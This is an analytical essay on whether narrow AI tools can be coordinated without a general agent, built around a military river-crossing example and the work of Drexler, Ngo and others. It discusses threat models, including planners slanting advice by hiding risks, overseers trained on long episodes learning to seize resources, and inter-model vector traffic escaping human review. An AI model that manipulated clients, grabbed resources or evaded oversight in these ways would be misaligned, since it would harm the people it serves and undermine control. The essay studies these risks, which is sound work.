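# Can narrow AI tools supply their own planning and integration?

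## What integration is, and what could supply it

Narrow AI is artificial intelligence built for one kind of task, or confined to one. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of research terms and tests, lists image generation and protein structure prediction as examples. A narrow tool may do its job better than any person and be useless for everything else. Large undertakings need many kinds of work, so organisations connect such tools, feeding one's output into the next, which is usually called composition. Researchers disagree about whether composition is enough for coordinated action towards a large aim. Some think the connecting work needs an AI that understands many subjects and picks its own steps towards a goal. Others think the connected system becomes such an AI, whether or not anybody planned it. The disagreement matters for safety because one influential proposal for getting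 the benefits of powerful AI without its worst risks depends on keeping each system's task narrow.

Suppose an army division has orders to take a port on the far side of a river, and its headquarters staff has five narrow tools that all work without error. An image recogniser picks out vehicles, guns and bridges in drone footage. A target ranker sorts them by military value. A scheduler assigns trucks to loads and roads. A drafting tool writes courses of action, the army's term for alternative outline plans. An assessment tool estimates the damage from a strike by comparing footage from before and after it.

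### What the five tools leave undone

The target ranker needs a measure of value, which the drone footage does not contain. If the division wants to land supplies at the port, the cranes are worth sparing, but if it only wants to deny the port to the enemy, they belong at the top of the list. The same tool, run on the same images, should give opposite answers depending on the division's aim, which has to come from outside. The U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019), its manual on how commanders direct forces, makes the point about people, stating that no specialised military function, alone or combined with others, has a purpose without command.

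Even with the aim settled, the tools' outputs will conflict. The ranker puts the main bridge near the top of its list because enemy reinforcements cross it, while the scheduler has routed the division's own fuel over the same bridge for the day after the attack. Neither output contains a mistake. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) lists conflicts between individually valid outputs among the hazards of assembled systems. A better ranker would not help, because somebody has to weigh delaying the enemy against delaying the fuel, and each tool measures only one of those.

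Integration also means putting the steps of the operation in order. Drones must find the guns on the far bank before artillery can silence them, and the guns must be silent before engineers can bring up bridging equipment, which the trucks must have delivered by then. The scheduler orders only the truck journeys. Harrell (2026), in *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III*, a U.S. Army paper on how division headquarters plan large-scale combat, insists that the plan for the whole force comes first and that targeting serves it. Even all-human staffs often fail at this integration. Harrell reports that in most of the exercises Army trainers observe, staffs skip the detailed analysis of their outline plan, and units then fight from documents with too little detail to synchronise anything.

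Now suppose the enemy withdraws during the night. All five tools keep working, and none registers a fault. The images show empty fields, the target list shrinks, and the trucks run on time, but the plan to fight across the river no longer has a purpose. The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, a publisher's extract from Army doctrine, describes how a human staff detects this kind of change. Specialists look for "variances" from the order in their own fields, and an integrating cell then compares the current situation with the expected one. That comparison requires a record of what the plan led everyone to expect, which none of the five tools keeps.

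The last part of integration is replanning. Harrell treats any plan as an interim product, and he wants every meeting with the commanding general to cover where the division is, where it should be and what needs to change. With the enemy gone, the division might drop the strike list, move the trucks to another road and ask the drafting tool for ways to pursue. A change like that affects every tool at once and includes deciding to stop using some of them.

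Integration means deciding which tools to use, in what order and with what trade-offs, so that their outputs serve one aim. The integrator is whatever does this work. The U.S. Army already treats integration as a separate job and assigns it to small "integrating cells". According to Harrell, a division's plans cell is authorised nine people and its future operations cell five, in headquarters that can have more than 580.

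Integration includes choosing some aims, even when a commander sets the main one. Richard and colleagues distinguish command, which sets the intent and the starting conditions, from control, which adjusts things as the situation develops. The distinction helps, but some choices of aim still fall outside command. *Mission Command* reprints a 1905 regulation under which an order should stress the object and leave the means open. A commander who orders the port taken intact has not said whether to spare the bridge, so whoever integrates will have to settle that and many other smaller aims.

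### Four possible integrators

The simplest candidate is a fixed pipeline, a program written in advance that runs the tools in a set order. Images go to the ranker, the ranked list goes to the drafting tool, the chosen draft goes to the scheduler, and the assessment tool reports at the end. *Building effective agents*, a guide for software developers from the AI company Anthropic, uses "workflow" for systems in which predefined code connects language models (AI systems trained on text) with other tools. It recommends one common type of workflow, a chain of steps, for tasks that split cleanly into fixed subtasks.

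A pipeline's programmer must supply nearly all of its knowledge beforehand, including the steps the operation needs, how many hours of enemy delay are worth one lost fuel convoy, and what might go wrong. The program can contain checks and branches, so that the scheduler switches to ferries if the bridge is down, but only if somebody thought of ferries in advance. Such a pipeline may be enough for an operation much like the last ten.

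A price or routing mechanism requires less of its designer. A router sends each request to the tool that handles that kind best. It needs a reliable way to tell the kinds apart and a list of what each tool does well, but no information about the river. Prices can also settle trade-offs. Suppose each tool has a budget and software that bids on its behalf for scarce things such as truck-hours, drone flights and even the survival of the bridge. To keep the bridge standing, the scheduler's software would bid up to the value of the fuel that will cross it. To destroy it, the ranker's software would bid up to the value of the delay. The higher bid wins, without anyone having to understand the whole operation. *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), compares such arrangements to financial markets, where price signals combine many individual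 decisions into abilities that no participant has alone.

The bids have to be in a common currency, though, and whoever sets the budgets has already decided how much fuel delaying the enemy is worth. Sequence is also a problem, because bridging equipment is worth little while guns cover the river, so its price depends on a strike that another bidder has not yet bought. Economists who study firms know a version of this difficulty. *How Lumpy AI Services?*, a 2019 post by the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives the standard finding that a company does better to make a thing itself when the thing must fit tightly with its core decisions and when a contract with an outsider is hard to write. A river crossing under fire looks like such a case.

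Armies have always relied on human officers for integration. These officers must know what the commander wants and why, what each tool's output means, and when to distrust it. No single officer has to master every speciality. In Harrell's account, the plans cell seats planners for manoeuvre, intelligence, fires and supply together, and they consult specialist sections. Human integration is therefore also made up of separate parts, and it can fail when work passes from one part to another. Harrell complains that one cell typically hands its plan to the next by dropping files in a folder; he wants a face-to-face briefing over a map. AI could take over much of the planning and still leave officers in charge of the trade-offs. In a 2018 talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, imagined planning systems that offer military leaders a range of options. The leaders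 would decide how much harm to civilians, or to their own standing abroad, to accept for a given effect on the opposing force.

The remaining candidate is an AI model that calls the tools itself. Anthropic reserves the word "agent" for systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use. It also describes an intermediate form in which a central model breaks a task into subtasks that weren't listed in advance, delegates them to other models and combines the results. Militaries are already buying systems of this general sort, and Richard and colleagues apply the pattern to a military headquarters. In one of their hypothetical scenarios, a planning system receives a campaign objective, has subordinate agents model supply, strikes and intelligence collection, and merges their answers into courses of action. When the enemy moves, the system changes its priorities without being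 asked.

Such a model needs a description of what each tool does and where it fails. It also needs an aim stated fully enough to guide it when something unforeseen happens. "Take the port" is not enough, but "take the port in working order by Friday" might be. After each step it needs fresh information, or it will keep making plans that rely on a bridge that no longer exists. Anthropic recommends model-directed systems for problems where nobody can predict the number of steps, and warns that they cost more and that their errors can compound.

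A headquarters could mix these by running routine supply through a pipeline, letting a model draft the plans and leaving the decision about the bridge to a colonel.

### Breadth, learning and agency

People who ask whether an integrator would have to be "general" may mean that it covers many kinds of task, that it can learn new ones, or that it pursues aims. An AI system can do some of these without the others, so one can't be inferred from another just because adult humans do all three.

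Breadth is how many kinds of task a system can do. *Defining AI Agents* reports a disagreement over how to measure it. In 2023, Morris and colleagues sorted systems into narrow and general. In 2025, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected that generality comes in degrees and proposed five levels, the highest of which covers the whole range of human cognitive tasks. On a scale like that, the five tools together score higher than any one of them, and a sixth would raise the score again, so breadth can come from simply adding tools.

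Drexler distinguishes learning from competence, observing that we call a child intelligent because the child can learn, and an expert intelligent because the expert can already do difficult things. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a long report with the same title as the talk, adds that if a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, we would still recognise the intelligence in the scientist's solutions. The separation is routine in software, where each released version of a system can stay unchanged while a separate process trains its successor. Drexler therefore equates general intelligence with an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and he does not require the system that uses those capabilities to be the one that develops them. If the staff needs forecasts of the river's depth and has a development service build a tool to make them,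 then on his account the arrangement as a whole has gained a capability, though none of the original five tools has changed.

Agency concerns why a system does what it does. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a testable definition of agents as systems that would adapt their policy, their rule for choosing actions, if those actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm that sets its price for profit would change it if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock blocking a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider. A thermostat alone is not an agent either, because it would go on switching the heater as before if someone rebuilt the heater to cool the room. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the change, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent.

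The test distinguishes fairly well between the possible integrators. Suppose the enemy brings up ferries, so destroying bridges no longer slows it down. A pipeline with no branch for ferries would keep striking bridges. Officers who heard about the ferries would pick other targets, and so would an AI model that properly accounted for the assessment reports. By this definition, a staff that can replan for surprises includes at least one agent, which may be a human.

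That is little cause for alarm by itself, because even very simple systems meet the definition. In an example from Kenton and colleagues, a mouse in a row of three squares counts as an agent, although its only choice is whether to go left or right, depending on where the cheese usually is. Drexler describes a translation program that uses knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives, but only to turn one text into another. He calls it superintelligent but does not think it is an agent. Safety researchers worry about systems that combine wide ability with open-ended aims, which can give a system reason to gather resources and prevent its own shutdown. Richard and colleagues treat agency as a continuum, which seems right here, because what matters about an integrator is how far its aims extend.

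### Why it matters what does the integrating

The case for narrow AI as a safety measure rests on giving each system a bounded task, with a set end, set resources and no goal for what happens afterwards. A scheduler that produces a timetable and stops would gain nothing by seizing more computers. Hanson sums up the reasoning on Overcoming Bias: an AI service with a narrow enough task is unlikely to take over the world to complete it. Drexler goes further, suggesting that a world organised around such services could avoid or contain the extreme risks of AI while gaining the benefits of very capable systems.

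If only an AI with wide understanding and long-range aims could run the five tools together, the headquarters would end up with the system it had meant to avoid, and that system would have five excellent tools to use. Keeping people in the role avoids this outcome but is slower, and in a war even a few hours' delay may be too long. Peter McCluskey, a commentator whom Hanson quotes, considered a project to cure cancer in which humans check each subtask. He guessed that the checking might add hours or months compared with handing the project to a single AI agent, and he was unsettled by how close that came to a real incentive to use the single agent.

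Drexler argues that integration is one more bounded service that AI can provide under human direction. He calls the whole model Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). Several of his critics hold that an integrator good enough to compete would itself have to be an agent with a broad understanding of the world. Tomašev and colleagues propose a "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) hypothesis, in which the general intelligence is the connected network rather than any one member of it. The network can still be a general intelligence, in a weaker sense, when it hands some of the narrow jobs to people.

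## The view that integration is one more bounded service

In his 2019 report, Drexler holds that combinations of specialised services can supply complex ones, and that coordinating those services is itself a service that somebody can build. He would in effect offer the headquarters with five tools a sixth, which would take the commander's aim, work out what the other five can contribute and return a plan. The sixth tool might contain far more knowledge of war than any officer has, but its task would end when it returned the plan.

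Drexler's model includes integration as a service by definition. By "comprehensive" he means roughly what other people mean by "general" in AGI, so a full set of services would include one that coordinates the rest and gives the user a single, seamless point of contact. In his view, anyone who thinks a general agent could do something the services could not has either misunderstood the model or judged it unworkable. But the definition doesn't guarantee that a service capable of integrating the others will stay bounded. To show that, Drexler has to explain how the integration would be done.

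### Planning as design work

Drexler takes engineering design as his model of planning. The case is demanding, and awkward for him, because a good design system has to model the physical world, make plans and talk to people, the abilities that worry safety researchers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had warned in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a machine which only answers questions might still use the people who consult it as unwitting tools.

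Drexler proposes dividing the job. A conversational front end turns the customer's words, sketches and gestures into an informal description. A second component turns that description into a formal specification, with objectives and constraints, consulting the customer as needed. The core of the system then runs a generate-and-test loop, in which it proposes a design, simulates it, scores it against the specification and tries again. Good designs go into a library for reuse. People, with AI help, compare the finished designs with competing ones and decide whether to build any. Experience with the built product informs later designs.

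For the river crossing, the front end would prompt the general to specify whether "take the port" means capturing it with the cranes working. The specification might then require capturing the port by Friday with four of the six cranes intact, using no more than two days' fuel. The core would generate thousands of sequences of strikes, bridging and truck movements, simulate each one and pass the best dozen to the officers.

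No component in this arrangement has the job of bringing about a state of the world. Developers would judge the front end on whether its description matches what the customer meant, and the generator on how its candidates score in simulation. A high-scoring plan counts as a success for the generator even if the officers discard it. Separate development services improve the components, so no component has the job of improving itself. Drexler expects pressure for efficiency to keep each component limited to its task, because extra abilities cost money to train and run. He compares such components to a racing car, which can't carry a load of passengers.

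A planner might still slant its advice so that people follow it. Drexler argues that this depends on what the planner is optimised for. Let *p* be the probability that the client follows a piece of advice, and *V* the expected value of the result if they do. If rejected advice is worth nothing, a system optimised for results in the world will maximise *p* × *V*. Suppose plan A is worth 10 and has a 50% chance of being accepted, while plan B is worth 8 and has a 90% chance. The system recommends B, which scores 7.2 against 5 for A, and it can raise the score further by hiding B's risks, which increases *p*. A system optimised for *V* alone recommends A and gains nothing from persuasion, because *p* is not part of its score. Drexler thinks it would be better still for the system to set out several options with their costs and risks and let the client choose.

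The argument is sound as far as it goes, but somebody has to measure *V*. If developers measure it by how satisfied their clients are, *p* affects the measure again, even though nobody has explicitly included it. Drexler concedes that competition could push developers to do this, as it pushes publishers towards stories that attract attention whether or not they are true.

Design is also an easier case than war. Engineers can review a drawing of a bridge without it going out of date, but a plan to fight across the river no longer applies once the enemy leaves. The design system can handle such changes by starting again from the top with new information, which keeps each run bounded. Something then has to notice that the old plan no longer fits and order another run. Drexler includes continuous monitoring of whatever people have built, so the information would be available, but in his account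 the customer still decides whether to act on it.

### How much a coordinator has to know

Drexler thinks human organisations show that a coordinator doesn't need to know everything the specialists know. A firm that makes chemicals needs organic chemistry, mechanical engineering, financial management and customer relations. Different people can learn these subjects at the same time because each depends little on the others. The knowledge needed to manage the whole firm has only "limited overlap" with the knowledge in each speciality. The manager has to know that the reactor must be ready before the first order is due, but can leave the reaction itself to the chemists.

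Drexler also points to a machine translation system that Shazeer and colleagues described in 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few of the system's thousands of small "expert" networks. All the experts had the same design and nobody assigned them specialities, but during training they came to handle different aspects of grammar and meaning. This arrangement allowed the model's capacity to grow by up to a thousand times. Drexler concludes that division of labour emerges even in tasks that look indivisible, and expects the incentive to specialise to grow as tasks get broader.

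This is decent evidence that specialisation improves performance. It is weaker evidence about integration, because the manager in that system only had to pick experts for a short piece of text. It also learned which experts to pick by being trained jointly with them on the quality of the final translation. A headquarters that buys five tools from five suppliers does not get a manager trained with them in this way.

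Another of Drexler's examples shows both the appeal of separate components and what they require. A driving system trained only on roads will seldom encounter a child running after a ball. If a model of human behaviour is trained on many settings, including playgrounds, its training data will include many examples, so the driving system does better to consult that model than to learn about people from traffic. But the driving system has to recognise when a traffic problem depends on how a child will behave.

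Because of this "limited overlap", a coordinator can know much less than its specialists combined and still need knowledge that none of them could give it. To settle the conflict over the bridge, for example, the integrator doesn't need the ranker's knowledge of targets or the scheduler's knowledge of roads, but it does need to understand the battle as a whole. In Drexler's organisations, the coordinators are people, who already have a general understanding of the world.

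### Sending each task to the nearest service

Drexler's most technical proposal describes how a large collection of services could look like one general system from outside. It uses vectors, lists of numbers that represent things. Machine-learning systems routinely learn to turn pictures, sentences and products into vectors so that similar things get similar lists. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, found by multiplying them entry by entry, adding up the results and dividing by the product of their lengths. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two vectors picked at random almost always have a cosine close to 0, so a value well above that is evidence that the things they represent are similar.

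He suggests representing tasks and services as vectors in the same space. A task's vector would record whether the job involves vision, planning or language, what it is about, what kind of output the user wants, and limits such as speed or size. A service's vector would record what it does well. Developers would train both kinds of vector together, so that a short distance between a task and a service predicts that the service will perform the task well.

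A toy version of matching tasks to tools uses three numbers, for how far a job involves images, language and terrain. "Find the damaged bridges in this footage" might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.4), the damage assessment tool (0.8, 0, 0.6) and the drafting tool (0.1, 0.9, 0.2). The task's cosine similarity is 0.97 with the assessment tool and 0.28 with the drafting tool, so it goes to the assessment tool. Searching on a large scale is already practical. Drexler cites an algorithm that finds a hundred near neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds on a single processor, and the retailer Alibaba uses it to recommend products from a stock of billions.

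Drexler pictures the services as tiles on a floor, with larger tiles for broader services and bare patches where no service exists. A task that no service covers passes to a second layer of services that build services. There, a system that has learned how to learn new tasks quickly could train a tool to fill the gap. This system covers a broad range of tasks but is slow, because the first user has to wait and pay for data and computing. Below it are AI research services that can try out new designs, training algorithms and datasets, and these are broader and slower still. Other development services build the services that do the building, a regress Drexler describes as "loopy, not infinite".

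The tiling plausibly explains how services could cover a broad range of tasks, and how the headquarters could get its forecasts of the river's depth, but it leaves out much of how integration would work. A lookup can find the best service for a task, but the general's order is to take the port, and someone has to break that order into tasks before a lookup can help. Drexler expects high-level services to work by delegating to narrower ones, so the order would presumably go to a planning service, which would send out requests of its own. That is coherent, but the integration then happens inside the planning service, and the tiling doesn't help us decide whether that service is bounded or an agent.

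Matching tasks one at a time also does not resolve conflicts like the one over the bridge. Prices might settle some of them, but Drexler does not include prices in the tiling. He offers the floor mainly as a way of thinking about general capability, however, and says it would still be useful if engineers found a better method than vectors.

### Whether rational parts add up to one agent

Even if the services work and an integrator connects them, the whole system may not behave as a single agent. Drexler calls the case for expecting a system of very capable, rational agents to behave as one larger agent "extraordinarily weak", though many people in AI safety have assumed that it will.

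The assumption draws on a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Under the theorem, an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some numerical function, called its utility. Drexler observes that these conditions are very easy to meet. A system that does nothing meets them, and so does one that acts only once, because it makes no second choice that could contradict the first. A system can therefore be rational in this sense at any level of intelligence, and without having any ambition.

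There is also no canonical way to add up the utilities of several agents. The theorem fixes a utility function only up to its zero point and scale, so doubling all its values leaves the preferences it represents unchanged. Suppose the ranker's utility is 1 for destroying the bridge and 0 for sparing it, and the scheduler's utilities are the reverse. The two options have equal totals, but doubling either tool's utilities gives that tool's preferred option the higher total, and nothing about the tools determines which scale is right.

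A group of rational agents can even choose in ways that no utility function describes. For example, three AI critics might vote on plans A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. The group then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two votes to one. No utility function can score A above B, B above C, and C above A. Drexler adds the standard game theory result that rational agents can end up with an outcome they all like less than another they could have had.

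He thinks competition between services helps the client, who can have one service propose a plan and another look for faults in it. Some services will be fixed functions, which can't bargain with other services or adjust to anyone else's purpose. A client can also choose between competing services, which a single agent doesn't contain.

All this shows that rational parts *need not* form a single maximiser. They still could, and this matters for integration because an integrator exists to remove exactly this kind of disorder. A headquarters with circular preferences would destroy the bridge on Monday and send fuel to it on Tuesday. To prevent that, the staff sets an exchange rate, such as one convoy for three hours of enemy delay. The rate may be arbitrary, but once everybody plans by it, the headquarters behaves for that operation much as if it had one utility function, and better integration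 makes the resemblance closer.

Drexler's remaining claim is about scope. The headquarters' function covers a single operation and ends on Friday, so the headquarters has no reason to gather power for the years afterwards. In this respect it really does differ from the agent people fear, although Richard Ngo and other critics doubt that such limited coordinators could compete with general agents.

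The point about going to a competitor is weaker. A visitor to the headquarters can question the intelligence officer and ignore the supply officer, but the division still acts as one when ordered. Elsewhere in the report, Drexler promises a seamless point of contact, which would take the choice away from most users because they would deal only with the coordinator.

Drexler concedes that people could combine services into a unitary agent with all its usual dangers, since services can in principle be fully general. He also thinks the unintended emergence of agent-like behaviour "must be a real concern", because evolution made powerful agents out of lesser systems. He sees no bright line between agents and non-agents, or between safe services and unsafe agents. In one of his examples, a learning system with internet access and instructions to maximise the flow of money into certain accounts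 might discover that betting against a company's shares pays better if the power grid fails. He expects somebody to build the classic general agent unless others actively prevent it, and hopes the world will have strong AI services for its defence by then.

If there is no clear line, "bounded" must be a matter of degree. An integrator that plans one river crossing has a set end. One that does the same kind of work to run a ten-year campaign, choosing its own intermediate aims and drawing on whatever supplies it can get, is hard to distinguish from an agent. Drexler also accepts that a broad, extensible and integrated set of services "in itself constitutes general artificial intelligence", and rejects only the further assumption that it must be a single agent. His position is therefore closer than it may seem to the view that the connected system is the general intelligence.

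*How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic essay on the forum LessWrong, recommends reading Drexler as mapping options rather than predicting or prescribing what people will build. Read that way, he only has to show that general agents are not necessary. But a chapter of his 2019 report also argues that they offer "no compelling value" beyond what services provide. That is a claim about incentives, so evidence of how people actually build AI can support or weaken it. According to a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the essay lists when people might still want agents among the questions Drexler leaves underexplored.

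### From narrow services to bounded roles

The report came out just before large language models took off, and Drexler did not foresee them in it. He had found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Soon afterwards, single models were translating, writing code and answering medical questions. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* (2025), he admits that he had no idea how strong and general they would become, but maintains that the broader picture survives. It does, but he had to change it, and the later versions depend much less on systems having narrow abilities and much more on giving them narrow assignments.

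Drexler set out the "open agency" model in 2023. "Agency" here means an organisation, as opposed to an agent. People supply goals as prompts to several generative models, which produce a variety of plans, most of which are discarded. Independent critics compare the remaining plans and help people choose. Various task-oriented agents then carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with schedules and budgets, while other systems monitor the results and prompt revisions. Because the goal is only part of the prompt, people can replace it without having to persuade the planner to give it up.

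Drexler accepts a single agent for tasks with fast decision cycles, such as driving or playing a board game. He proposes agencies for work that combines many skills over time, such as building a factory or developing a drug. But he notes that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". His agency model describes roles, and one large, arbitrarily capable AI model could fill any or all of them.

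In Drexler's 2019 account, the coordinator was one specialist among others. By 2023 it could be a system able to do every job but instructed to do only one, which changes what the view can claim about narrow tools. Such a system counts as narrow only if it follows that instruction, so the safety of the arrangement comes to depend on the budgets, the critics and the people making the choices. Drexler grants that language models can play the role of agents, and that some had threatened people they took for enemies. He hopes the structure of roles will contain any bad tendencies that remain after training.

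*How and Why to Read Drexler on AI* describes the idea of decomposed agency as an outgrowth of his thinking. The idea divides the agent itself into goals, an understanding of its situation, an ability to plan and some means of acting. People have all of these in one body, but they can also be supplied separately. A patient in a coma contributes only wishes, and the doctor does the rest. A navigation app plans a route to any address without having a destination of its own. On this view, planning is a function that takes a situation and a goal and returns an action. In the headquarters, the general could supply the goal, the image recogniser the situation, an AI model the plan, and the guns and trucks the means.

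Each handover between these parts takes extra work, because the planner has to learn why the cranes matter as well as that they do. The separation also may not survive training. Planning for a goal one doesn't hold is clearly possible, since a person can work out how to burgle a house without intending to do it. But the training that makes a model good at planning for any goal may also give it some goals. Even if the separation is clean, the headquarters is still an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition when the four parts work together, because it changes its actions when their effects would change. The separation does let people inspect the goal, replace the planner or take away the trucks without dismantling the rest.

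By 2025 Drexler was describing the coordinator as a kind of specialist. In *Orchestrating Intelligence* he argues that large models will concentrate on understanding requests, keeping track of context and high-level reasoning, while smaller models supply depth. His argument rests partly on the cost of training, which grows with the number of a model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) multiplied by the amount of training text. The best amount of text grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so cost rises with the square of model size. The budget for one model of 500 billion parameters would pay for 100 models of 50 billion or 10,000 of 5 billion, with ten or a hundred times as many parameters in total, respectively. These totals somewhat overstate the small models' advantage, because each must learn language before it can learn a specialty, and much of what they learn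 will be the same. Drexler also notes the added costs of finding experts, preparing data and getting the models to work together.

Drexler's best example is Biomni, a system from a Stanford research group in which a language model directs 150 specialised biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases. It shows that an AI model can integrate far more tools than the headquarters has. Its makers, though, call it a "general-purpose biomedical AI agent". Drexler thinks the word "agentic" obscures more than it explains, and that the ability to coordinate is what matters. He also says that industry adoption is rapid, but his figures come from an AI-written summary that he had not checked and that he asks readers not to cite.

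Drexler compares the coordinating model to the central processor of a computer, to the prefrontal cortex and to the main contractor on an aircraft. These comparisons have conflicting implications, since a processor follows a program that somebody else wrote, whereas the prefrontal cortex belongs to an agent and a contractor is an organisation with interests of its own. In all three, though, the coordinator need not contain the skills it calls on. Drexler therefore suggests that developers filter a coordinator's training data to limit what it knows, and give it selective access to outside resources. He thinks a good coordinator needs to know what to ask for and can get the answers elsewhere. But he also sees a danger, since a model with minimal capabilities of its own "could direct enormous AI resources".

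One of his forecasts is hard to reconcile with the open agency model. In 2023 he considered the model safer partly because plans would be written descriptions that other components and, with some caveats, people could read. In 2025 he predicted that models would stop exchanging text and pass each other vectors instead, because that is more efficient. People can't read vectors, so even if the written plan at the top survived, the traffic between coordinator and specialists, where much of the integration would happen, would become harder to check.

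Drexler gives his fullest account of delegation in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, a synthesis of two years of essays. In his account, competing models propose plans and criticise each other's. People choose among the plans, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems carry out bounded tasks with set authority and resources, and assessment feeds back into both the means and the ends. He compares this to the institutions that sent spacecraft to the Moon, where no one person understood everything and no unified agent was in control. He expects the components' opposed roles as competitors, critics and monitors to hinder collusion.

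This scheme divides integration into separate tasks. Planners draw up the sequence, critics find the conflicts, people settle the trade-offs, and monitors detect that the enemy has gone. This answers the objection that one component must understand everything. The Moon comparison gives the argument only limited support, because every post in those institutions was held by a human with a general grasp of the project's purpose. As long as officers choose among the plans, they supply the aims. If an AI model took over the choosing, the same loop of planning, acting and revising would run without a person in it, and it would look very like the agent that Drexler says nobody needs. He expects leaders to keep strategic choices for themselves.

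Readers on LessWrong harshly criticised the essay, which Drexler had produced with a good deal of help from an AI model. In the comments on *How and Why to Read Drexler on AI*, several called it vague, and one disputed its claim that optimisation means minimising resource use, arguing that a salesman optimises by selling as much as possible. The commenter has a point, because a service told to finish a fixed job with as few resources as possible will limit what it uses, but one told to achieve as much as possible will take whatever resources it can get. An integrator could behave either way depending on how people word its task, so a fixed goal such as "take the port by Friday" is much safer than an open-ended one such as "weaken the enemy".

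Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, received the essay more favorably in *My agents are working. Are yours?* (Clark, 2026), finding much of Drexler's case for building institutions around AI sensible. The same newsletter contains a small test of the view. For several years Clark had been trying to get Anthropic's model Claude to collect his old newsletters and make them searchable. This time, Claude took less than an hour to copy the site, install the software, convert the texts into vectors, build the search system and add an interface. Clark writes that a year earlier it could do such steps separately but not together.

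This integration was a bounded task, with a clear end and nothing to gain from going further, and in that respect it fits Drexler's account well. But the integrator was a general-purpose model working as an agent. Clark was also already planning the next stage, in which "lieutenant" agents would assign work to the others while he slept, and he expected a high-level impression of his personality and goals to guide his agents more and more. An assistant that finds its own work in this way no longer has a task with a set end.

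## The view that the integrator must be an agent

Several of Drexler's critics think that an assistant like Clark's was always going to end up finding its own work. *Comments on CAIS* (2019), which the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo wrote after conversations with Drexler, condenses their objection into a dilemma. It is harder to ensure that a more powerful service is safe by itself, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

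The headquarters with five tools has the weak kind of service. Each tool is easy to check, but officers still have to turn the outputs into an attack themselves. Suppose the staff then buys a tool that can take the order "capture the port" and return a whole operation, including what to do if the enemy leaves. The new tool does the integration for the officers, but they can't easily check its judgement, and the good behaviour of the other five is no evidence that it will behave well.

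There could still be a range of capability in which services are weak enough to check and strong enough to combine. Ngo's other arguments are meant to show that this range is small or nonexistent.

### Work that does not divide

Ngo argues that many complex tasks don't split into separable parts. His example is writing his own comments. He had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas, which came from conversations and reading, changed as he wrote, and drew on a wide range of background knowledge. He could not see how several services could together understand a high-level idea, or how a single service that understood it would work with another that wrote the essay.

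A commander's intent is similar. "Take the port in working order" is a short message, but an officer who knows the general may also know that the port has to feed a city by winter and that the general would accept a week's delay to save the cranes. Any of this might matter when something unforeseen happens, and nobody can know beforehand which part will. A message between two software services, by contrast, contains only what its designers thought to include.

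Ngo objects to requiring that people specify, or even understand, what each module does and how it communicates with the rest, not to modules themselves. He observed in 2019 that systems trained end to end, as a whole and on the final result, were already beating systems assembled from designed parts. Suppose the target ranker sends the truck scheduler a list of scores. If developers trained the two together on the outcomes of simulated battles, the ranker might come to send several hundred unlabelled numbers instead, some of which happened to track how likely each gun was to move overnight. The trucks would run better, but officers could no longer say what either tool's job was. Drexler's safety case depends on each service performing a known task. Ngo points out that, without that condition, one could call each lobe of the human brain a "service", and the combination would be unsafe in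 all the usual ways.

Drexler answered this argument in correspondence with Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who had published a summary of the 2019 report. He argued that end-to-end training suits a single task, whereas a broad set of abilities contains many tasks, each with its own route from input to result. Organic chemistry, ancient Greek and traffic planning, for example, need few direct links to each other. He added that if some mechanism can integrate abilities inside an opaque agent, engineers can use the same mechanism to integrate services, for instance by letting them exchange vectors or by jointly training those that often work together.

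He is surely right about chemistry and Greek. His argument is weaker for a river crossing, because targeting, supply and bridging affect one another hour by hour. He is also right about mechanisms, but once services train together and communicate in vectors, people can no longer say what each one does, and being able to say that was the reason for having services.

Ngo also argues that a broad system would be more efficient than many separate services. People use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services likewise need the same grasp of language, terrain and human behaviour, building it once takes less work, especially if the resulting system can learn new jobs without retraining. Large language models have since supported this argument, as Drexler more or less concedes in his later writings. But the argument only shows that the integrator would be broad.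 A system can be very broad and have no aims, like Drexler's translation program, so Ngo needs a further argument to show that a broad integrator would be an agent.

### The overseer

Ngo argues that even if developers build a large stock of bounded, effective modules, combining them for new tasks would still take a broad understanding of the world. He imagines an "overseer" service trained to do this. The overseer would need superhuman planning ability and a great deal of knowledge, and its training would probably need arbitrarily long episodes so that it could carry out and monitor complex plans.

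An episode is the stretch of activity over which training adds up a system's score, so its length determines which consequences count. Suppose that taking a neighbouring division's trucks loses the overseer one point that day because of the disruption, and gains it 0.2 points on every day after that. In one-day episodes the seizure scores −1, and training discourages it. In sixty-day episodes it scores −1 + (59 × 0.2), or 10.8, and training encourages it, even if nobody intends this. Apollo Research's *Science of Scheming* describes the same incentive in AI research, where agents with more computing power are more likely to produce results that earn reward, so training on long tasks can reinforce gathering resources and getting around rules.

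An overseer that had goals could use the modules to reach them. By assumption, some combination of modules performs well on most complex tasks, so the overseer would have the means to do most things it might try. Making each module safe on its own would not protect against this, since a truck scheduler, for example, works the same way whoever is using it.

The reasoning is strong until it turns to goals. Ngo writes that an overseer may be dangerous *if* it is goal-oriented, and that he is much less confident that training would keep an overseer bounded than he is for other services. This is a reason to worry about the training, but it does not prove that the integrator must be an agent with its own aims.

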